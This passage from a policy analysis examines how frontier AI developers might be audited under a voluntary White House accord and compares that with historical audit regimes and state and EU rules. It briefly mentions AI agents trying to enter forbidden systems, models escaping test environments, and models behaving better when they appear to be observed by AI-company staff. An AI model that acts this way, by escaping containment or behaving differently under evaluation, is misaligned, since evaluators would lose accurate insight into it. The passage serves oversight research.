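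Hiring an auditor early can be reasonable. Financial auditors also start planning before the end of the year they examine. An auditor who sees a draft standard can warn that a phrase such as "staff review alerts promptly" is too vague to test, and the company can change it to "within one hour". But auditors who suggest the controls as well as the wording will later have to judge their own work. ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, so a careful audit firm might agree only to preparatory work in December.

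The bigger difficulty is that the January standards are internal, which seems to leave each company free to write its own. Suppose one developer's standard requires software to check all of its AI agents' sessions inside the company, while a second developer's requires checking a random 5 percent. Each company's agents try to enter a forbidden system in 10 sessions. If the software recognises every attempt in the sessions it checks, the first developer will catch all ten, while the second will have only about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^10). Both companies could still get a clean report, because both sets of controls are operating as intended.

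The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They could agree on a common minimum that rules out the 5 percent check, or settle on whatever all six already do.

It is also unclear what the auditor will do. In September the companies promised an "auditor or evaluator" who would assess controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said in December that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuous work, and model safety is broader than the operation of a company's controls. The difference may only be loose drafting, but a company and its auditor will have to choose one meaning when they write the contract.

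### Who qualifies, and who is independent

Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objects that the companies have not defined who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them. Customers might take that report as an endorsement of the whole system.

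Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, defined criteria and independent quality reviews. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules like these would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. Her complaint is still correct, and anyone can check it against the four commitments. Her remedy is more debatable. Requiring accreditation could exclude a small research group that is very good at testing models, and an accreditation body would first need to know what a competent test of a frontier model looks like. Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate".

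Another auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The SOC 2 market shows why careful auditors worry about being undercut, though they would also benefit from higher barriers to entry.

Accounting firms have begun to interpret the accord for clients. In November, EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), by Smith, Link and colleagues, which presents the accord to boards alongside ways to strengthen AI governance through "more active oversight". The signatories promised only that a board committee would oversee the safety work, receive reports and make sure that problems get fixed. Only six companies signed, so most boards have promised nothing. One of the EY authors is a partner in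 risk consulting, a service that a worried board might buy. The advice may be sensible, but Lauren Edelman thinks vague duties acquire their content in this way.

The commitments leave the scope of the audit just as open. They cover training and deployment, but they don't settle whether an auditor must examine every model or only the main ones, or whether "deployment" includes a model that only the developer's own staff use. An unreleased model working on the company's computers could do serious damage there before any customer had seen it. The commitments also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, which goes to the board committee. Certificate authorities, by contrast, publish their audit reports, and browser makers can act on them.

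### Testing the model and testing the controls

The signatories allowed an "auditor or evaluator", which covers two quite different kinds of work. Technical evaluators try to get a model to write malicious software, explain how to make a pathogen or escape from a closed environment, and they study how it behaves when it does. Assurance firms test a company's controls by checking policies, settings, approvals and records to see whether staff do what the company says they do.

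A developer might claim to block internet access in all 400 of its test environments when staff have set up four of them wrongly. An assurance firm that picked 40 environments at random and compared their settings with the policy would have about a one in three chance of including a faulty one. With software to check the full list, it could find all four. A technical evaluator might instead put a capable model in one correctly configured environment and watch it try to get out. The model might find a route through an approved program, which an examiner comparing settings with the policy would have no reason to suspect. But the evaluator would learn little about the other 399 environments.

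A developer probably needs both kinds of check. Desai agrees that neither sort of expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 differ in much the same way.

Anthropic has started to use both. Two weeks after the accord, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

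Anthropic reasonably argues that it can't publish all of its safety information because some of it could help criminals or competitors, but that an outside evaluator with deep access can read it and tell the public what conclusion it supports. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rules out one conflict of interest, but a large consulting firm could have others, such as earning money by helping clients adopt the models it assesses.

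### Objections to evaluators inside the company

In a 12 September essay urging the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of this kind and asks several experts about the plan.

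Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. He argues that someone who receives a million documents will get no further than someone who receives none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise staff they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

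These two concerns conflict because an auditor who talks to staff every day will understand the company better but also like its staff more. The factory audits offer a little evidence on this. Teams with a returning member recorded slightly fewer violations, but those visits were far shorter than a posting inside an AI company. Rotating evaluators every year or two might preserve most of the benefit of daily contact, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

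Amodei reserved the right for Anthropic to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Chiodo goes too far, since nobody should publish a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon. The exception for proprietary information is more worrying because "proprietary" could describe almost anything inside a company. Letting the evaluator state how much the company removed and whether the removals changed the overall impression of the findings would partly remedy this.

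A model's behaviour can also mislead an evaluator. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit lab, reported on tests that kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. Frontier models tended to give more cautious answers and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's login might still see a slightly better-behaved model than the public does. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

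Chiodo proposes sampling what the model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right. A sample of last month's conversations can show how the model treats real users, but not what it would do with a tool it has never had.

Qualified people are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Six companies will be looking for such people before the end of December.

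### Levels of assurance for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a way to describe how far an audit went. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, wrote it with colleagues. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need deep and secure access to non-public information.

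Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies on the company for much of the information. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Governments might want that level for a treaty, since they could not assume that a rival's companies were honest. The proposed baseline for frontier developers is AAL-1, and the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced of them is AAL-2.

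Extra access would help auditors check, for example, a developer's claim that it stopped training a model as soon as a dangerous ability appeared. A low-level audit might rely on the training records that the company chose to hand over and an interview with the manager in charge. A more demanding audit would compare those records with the data centre's electricity use and activity logs to look for unrecorded training. An audit meant to withstand deception would need its own measurements, taken during training, that the company could not alter.

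Accountants' limited and reasonable assurance also describe depth. At either level, an accountant is supposed to be sceptical but normally works from records the client keeps. The AAL scale pays more attention to whether those records could be false. A board could use it to ask for a specific level instead of "an audit", and readers could then see when two reports differed in depth. But the levels would not supply the missing criteria. An auditor could establish beyond doubt that a company checks 5 percent of its agents' sessions and still have no basis for deciding whether that is enough.

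### What California, New York and the EU require

Existing rules deal with outside assessment in different ways.

| Source | Legal status | Outside assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outsider assesses the company's controls |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Large developers disclose how they use outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
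| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of meeting legal duties | Outsiders test the riskiest models, with exceptions |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks. Their reports on new models must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though a report could state that none were. Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory independent audits but dropped them before passing their laws.

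SB 53 could nevertheless make the accord easier to enforce. It bars large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote its promised audit into its framework, skipped the audit and then claimed to have complied, California's attorney general could sue. A company can avoid that risk by leaving the audit out of the framework.

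The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their compulsory duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the outside tests if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any.

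The second exception is realistic, given the shortage Chiodo describes, but it gives a reluctant company a reason not to search hard. The code also focuses on testing models, while the accord's signatories promised an assessment of controls, so an audit designed for one might not satisfy the other. Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025 and signed the White House accord a year later. It had several objections to the code, but the accord also asked for much less detail.

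### Compulsory testing and regulatory capture

In November 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, so an unfavourable finding could stop a training run, whereas under the accord it goes to a committee of the company's own board.

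David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In regulatory capture, an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, often at the expense of newcomers. For example, if compulsory evaluations cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on them, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Large developers might also have more influence over the tests and could favour ones their own models already pass.

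Lawmakers can deal with much of the cost problem by exempting small companies. California applies the main duties in SB 53 only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the same $20 million would be less than 4 percent of a covered developer's revenue. An exemption would not help a startup that grew past the limit, or one that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Amodei's motives are also hard to infer from the plan. Anthropic might gain from barriers to entry, but the government could block Anthropic's training too, and a compulsory wait would most hurt whichever company was ahead.

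Capture can also happen without legislation. Under the accord, six large companies will write their own minimum standards, choose and pay the auditors who apply them, and meet to decide what counts as best practice. Smaller developers and the public have no formal role. If Congress later turns the accord into law, as the signatories suggest it might, it could start from standards these companies have already agreed among themselves.

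## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nine of the audits described so far have run long enough, or been studied closely enough, to compare. The table shows the years from the start of each scheme to the public response listed beside it. It leaves out the AI agent certificates and the White House accord because they are too new to have a record.

| Case | Who wrote the criteria | Who paid the auditor | Who relied on the report | What they could do about a bad one | What public authorities did later | Years |
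| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal control (COSO) | Accounting and finance associations | The company | Investors | Sell their shares | The SEC accepted the framework | 11 |
| Orange Book | US Defense Department | The government | Government buyers | Refuse the product | Merged it into the Common Criteria | 15 |
| Common Criteria | Governments, with a target written by the vendor | The vendor | Mainly government buyers | Refuse the product | The US narrowed its tests; the EU built its own scheme | 16; 27 |
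| Privacy seals | Seal companies and industry groups | The website | Visitors | Leave the site, if they found out | The FTC punished false statements | 18 |
| Website certificates | Certificate authorities, browser makers and accountants | The certificate authority | Browser makers | Reject the authority or its auditor | Mostly left browser makers in charge | None |
| Sustainability reports | Accountants and other standard-setters | The reporting company | Investors, residents and others | Complain or sell their shares | The EU required limited assurance | About 23 |
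| SAS 70 and SOC 2 | The supplier, then the AICPA | The supplier | Business customers | Buy from someone else | The US built FedRAMP for its own purchases | 19 |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | The state | The plant | The pollution regulator | Close the plant or drop the auditor | Assigned auditors at random and fixed their fees | 19 |
| New York's bias audits | The city | The employer or vendor | Job applicants | Complain | The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement | 2 |

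Public authorities wrote at least part of the criteria in four of these cases, so we can ask whether the private schemes' problems come from being private.

### Borrowed methods

Auditors tend to extend the methods they already have. The SEC limited its internal control rule to financial reporting partly because accountants had rarely examined anything else. The practitioners O'Dwyer studied applied financial audit habits to sustainability reports, and the AICPA based SOC 2 on the format of SAS 70. Power's theory of how subjects become auditable would predict all of this.

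But borrowing from accountants doesn't explain why audits go wrong, because audits that didn't copy financial ones also had serious problems. The Orange Book came out of research on secure computers, New York's impact ratio resembles one that federal agencies use to detect discrimination, and Gujarat's auditors measured smoke and wastewater.

WebTrust is the most useful case here because the accountants took much the same general approach to online shops as to certificate authorities. Its failure with shops and success with authorities must therefore have come largely from who wanted the report. Borrowed methods explain what an audit looks like, and probably why a new one can spread quickly, but they are little help in predicting whether it will work.

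### Reports put to new uses

Readers often use a report for something its designers never intended. SAS 70 is the clearest example, since customers treated a report for financial auditors as proof of security. Office buyers could likewise take a C2 rating as approval to use a computer on a network, although the evaluators had tested it without one.

Privacy seals also came to serve official purposes. According to JD Supra, TRUSTe's annual reviews were supposed to check compliance with the children's privacy law and with the US-EU Safe Harbor, a government programme for companies that handled Europeans' data. When TRUSTe skipped a review, it could therefore weaken the government programme as well as break a private promise.

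Some cases count against this explanation. Browser makers use WebTrust reports roughly as the accountants intended, yet auditors have still missed dangerous faults. Reports can also be as poor when nobody uses them as when people misuse them. In Gujarat the regulator barely used the reports for anything, and most job applicants in New York never saw one.

New uses of existing reports and frameworks can also lead to better audits. Demand for SAS 70 reports on security showed the AICPA that it could sell a proper security report. The SEC deliberately put COSO's framework to a new use, but changed the framework's scope first. Harm seems to occur when a report reaches readers who can't tell what it leaves out, as happened with SAS 70 reports once purchasing departments began to ask for them.

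### Who pays the auditor

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that payment matters, although it changed several things at once. The factory audits also suggest that payment matters. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* explains how the pressure can affect honest firms too. If clients can shop around for a favourable opinion, an auditor with stricter independence rules than New York's law requires will lose business to one without them. The paper therefore predicts that auditors will keep to the legal minimum, whether or not it is adequate.

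Client payment also has advantages. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites the Gujarat experiment as a warning about auditors who hope for repeat business, but it predicts that a private market would expand faster when demand rises and attract a wider range of skills.

Client payment probably makes most audits more lenient, but it can't explain why some are so much worse than others. In the table, the audited organisation or its supplier paid in every case except the Orange Book, yet the results varied a great deal. TRUSTe rarely expelled a website, while WoSign's auditor reported two embarrassing faults to the browser makers. The Orange Book teams took no money from vendors but ended up demanding documents that did little for security.

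### Who pays for the criteria

Money can also influence the people who write the criteria. *Global Private Governance* (Mattli and Büthe, 2005) examines this influence at the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards. The board answers to the SEC, which gives its standards legal force, and to a private foundation, which appoints its members and, until 2003, raised most of its money from voluntary business donations. Mattli and Büthe expect such a body to favor whichever overseer it depends on more for money and expertise.

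The record partly supports them. In 1976 a FASB rule made companies include gains and losses from currency translation in their current profits, as investors and analysts preferred. Large companies objected, and by 1979 FASB was working on a replacement. In 1992 the foundation's trustees urged FASB to drop a plan to count stock options as an expense, and it did.

After Enron, Congress replaced FASB's donations with compulsory payments from about 7,500 listed companies. FASB finally adopted a stock option rule in December 2004. The new funding may have helped, but companies were also less united by then, and the public had turned against them.

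Most private schemes in the table got their criteria from people who sold the audits or had to undergo them. These people could therefore soften an audit before anyone had hired an auditor. Randomly assigning auditors, as in Gujarat, would not prevent this.

### Who can reject a report

Browser makers can read the audit reports for website certificates and reject the bad ones, but most website visitors could not do this for privacy seals. This difference suggests that audits last when someone can read the reports and act on them.

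But the power to reject a report isn't enough. The FTC and Gujarat's regulator both had more legal authority than a browser maker. The FTC could have demanded better assessments of Facebook's privacy programme from the start. Gujarat's regulator could close plants and withdraw auditors' certificates, but it kept certifying auditors it knew were bad.

Browser makers also have a reason to act, because a bad certificate can harm their own users, and they don't have to wait for the yearly audit. Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store* quotes rules requiring certificate authorities to report incidents publicly, in Google's case "regardless of perceived impact." An authority's mistakes therefore accumulate in a public record that anyone can compare with its audit report.

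This record may also draw attention to the wrong mistakes. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the industry's rules and said that its attempts to fix the problem had created further errors, which it called "non-security related". If so, Google removed a large authority partly over errors that put nobody at risk. Google's complaint, however, concerned years of failures and broken promises to improve. A company that can't follow minor rules may also break important ones, but DigiNotar's weak firewall was far more dangerous than a badly formatted certificate and left no public trace.

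The ability to reject reports explains the difference between certificates and seals better than the other three explanations do. This ability is much more effective if the relying party also has its own evidence and a reason to use it.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems in several industries, looks at two features that these explanations mostly leave out. One is whether auditors have special rights, such as guaranteed access to evidence and protection from retaliation. The other is what anyone must do after the audit. New York requires no action after a bad result, and in Gujarat pollution fell mainly at the plants that the regulator was most likely to punish. If an audit's readers have no power of their own, a law that attached consequences to bad results could partly make up for that.

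### Four public responses

Regulators commonly adopt private criteria. *Public Law and Private Regulators in the Global Legal Space* notes that governments have long written private rules into law, and that international bodies now do the same with auditing and accounting standards. But regulators sometimes change a norm when they adopt it. The SEC narrowed the scope of COSO's framework and required a firmer conclusion from managers. The European Union accepted the depth of assurance that companies were already buying, but required it for the whole sustainability statement.

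The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced the accountants' own institute as the setter of auditing standards for listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose standards and budget need the SEC's approval. Accounting standards stayed with the private Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). NTIA notes that the SEC had recognised FASB's standards since 1973, and that the Act let it continue if FASB met certain conditions, including keeping its standards up to date. Critics had blamed both auditors and loopholes in accounting standards for the Enron scandal, so a scandal does not by itself determine which private rules survive.

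The FTC (2015) punished TRUSTe for misstatements, and its final order also bars the company from misstating which companies take part in its programmes. Punishing false statements spares a regulator from deciding what good privacy practice is, but it leaves weak criteria unchanged.

Authorities have mostly left the market alone on SOC 2 and website certificates. They may think the audits work well enough, but a private scheme can also reduce the demand for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments that tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict environmental regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

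Privacy seals don't fit that finding well. Congress passed no general privacy law even though TRUSTe, the largest scheme, had only about 500 licensees in 1999. Membership may matter less to legislators than it did in the experiments, or Congress may have had other reasons.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* offers a theoretical model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. The long gaps in the table are consistent with that delay but don't confirm it, since nobody knows how quickly the authorities would have acted without the private schemes.

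### Do early norms limit later choices?

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives reasons to think that early private norms are hard to change. It examines the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies that write most international product standards. Their committees decide a standard's scope and basic principles first and the details later. Once a draft moves to the next stage, participants can't reopen what they have settled unless the members reject the draft outright.

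A company that wants to influence a standard therefore has to get involved early. Büthe and Mattli surveyed managers and technical experts at companies in the United States and four European countries in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. When asked why they succeeded in changing a draft, 73 percent of the American respondents and 79 percent of the Europeans rated getting involved early as important or very important.

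European companies had the advantage of hearing about new standards earlier than American ones. By the public enquiry stage, the last chance to change a draft, 83 percent of European companies typically knew about a standard that would affect them, compared with less than 70 percent of American ones. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how countries organise standard-setting. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes on news and agrees on a common position. The United States has several hundred competing bodies that share news only with their members.

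Who prevails in setting international standards depends on more than market size. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli report that Americans tend to prevail in accounting standards, where their national institutions fit the international ones better, while Europeans tend to prevail in product standards.

A regulator that gets involved after a standard is published has missed all of these stages. It can still reject the standard or write its own, but faces three obstacles.

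The most obvious reason old norms persist is the cost of switching. Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* describes the SEC's 2008 timetable for moving American companies to international accounting standards, possibly from 2014. The change would have replaced about 25,000 pages of rules with 2,500. Companies would have had to retrain accountants, replace information systems and rewrite loan agreements and bonus plans. In 2024 NTIA still described FASB, which writes the American rules, as the SEC's designated standard-setter. Dozens of other countries did require the international standards, and the cost was small for those with little accounting tradition of their own. This fits the idea that old norms are hardest to replace when many people have built their work around them, though it doesn't prove that cost stopped the SEC.

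Trade law can also favour an existing standard. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on international standards unless these would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for the purpose. Other members can challenge a national rule that departs from an international standard. These duties concern traded products, so they put less pressure on a regulator choosing criteria for other audits, such as one of a company's privacy programme.

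The third obstacle is expertise, because a regulator that leaves the rules to a private body for decades may no longer have anyone who could write them. The SEC can legally take back FASB's job, but Mattli and Büthe call any suggestion that it might do so "an empty threat." By the mid-1990s FASB had about 85 staff, compared with around 25 in the office of the SEC's chief accountant. In 1997 FASB paid its board members $345,000 each, while the chief accountant earned $123,000.

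The audit cases support part of this argument. COSO's head start left the SEC few practical alternatives, though the SEC still changed important terms. European privacy regulators, by contrast, were free to require official approval of certification criteria because few companies had built much around the American seals.

The Orange Book also complicates the argument, because the officials who wrote it found it just as hard to revise. An agreement among many parties can be hard to change whether the parties are public or private.

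### Useful drafts or entrenched shortcuts

Supporters of private norms see them as tested drafts for regulators to use. They can point to NTIA's finding that letting private bodies lead under regulators' oversight had been "relatively effective" in American financial auditing, although the system had its critics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would set standards for auditors, subject to final government approval, and could fine them or revoke their accreditation. This is meant to keep AI auditing from becoming a "checkbox exercise."

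COSO's framework is the best example of a useful draft. The SEC could see how companies used it, consult the public and keep the parts it needed. Writing a framework from scratch would have taken much longer, and the result might have been no better.

The weakness of the useful-draft view is that it calls the draft "tested", when years of practice show only that auditors can complete an audit and that clients will pay for it, not that the audit achieves its purpose. The SEC did not ask for evidence that COSO's users had fewer frauds, and the European Commission planned to use ISSA 5000 before anyone had carried out an engagement under it. Privacy seals are the strongest evidence against the view, because after more than a decade of practice the popular ones had criteria that fell short of basic international guidelines. Gujarat is the only case in the table where an authority changed the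 rules after a study had measured the effect on outcomes, and that study was an experiment designed for the purpose.

Critics think private norms entrench whatever is easy to check, and sustainability reports provide some support for this view. Assurers check emissions more often than they check how a company treats people, and the European Union has now settled on limited assurance. Google's assessors also chose an easy test when they checked whether the company had a written privacy programme.

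Certificates are the strongest case against these critics. The industry's ban on SHA-1 forced companies to replace equipment, and its members later stopped letting people prove control of a domain through any port. SOC 2 also set broader criteria than SAS 70, although both were private.

The Orange Book and the Common Criteria raise a different objection, because low cost alone doesn't explain what their evaluators asked for. The evaluators wanted large amounts of design documentation, which was slow and expensive to produce. They seem to have preferred whatever left a record, which sometimes costs more than a direct test. Public officials, like private groups, can also prefer easy measurements. New York's officials chose a ratio that an auditor could calculate in a spreadsheet.

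Private norms have saved regulators a lot of drafting, but the critics are right that auditors favour subjects with good records. Public authorities also favour such subjects, so replacing a private norm with an official one may not fix the problem. Early norms are less fixed than the critics fear, since regulators improved some of those they adopted.

### Limits of the comparison

Most of these cases are here because they became large, caused a scandal or attracted a researcher, so they are not a random sample. Hundreds of small audit schemes may have closed and left little record, and others may have worked for decades without drawing attention.

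News coverage exaggerates how often audits fail. Suppose auditors carry out 1,000 audits and get 100 of them badly wrong. If reporters write about half of the bad audits and 1 percent of the good ones, readers will hear about 50 failures and 9 successes. Bad audits would make up about 85 percent of the known cases, but only 10 percent of all audits.

The table's nine rows are also too few to separate the four explanations cleanly. Even if each explanation were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations. The rows aren't fully independent, because the AICPA helped to create WebTrust, SAS 70 and SOC 2, and Sarbanes-Oxley increased demand for both COSO's framework and SAS 70 reports. All of the cases come from North America, Europe or India, or from Western-led international schemes. The number of years also depends on the starting date. For example, counting from SOC 2's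 launch instead of SAS 70's would reduce FedRAMP's 19 years to almost nothing.

The most serious gap is in the evidence on outcomes. Researchers measured pollution in Gujarat and compared the behaviour of websites with and without a privacy seal. For most of the other cases, the available figures are counts of certificates, reports, fees or violations that auditors recorded. Nobody seems to have compared the number of data breaches at similar cloud companies with and without a SOC 2 report, so an audit that many people dismiss as paperwork could prevent a good deal of harm or almost none.
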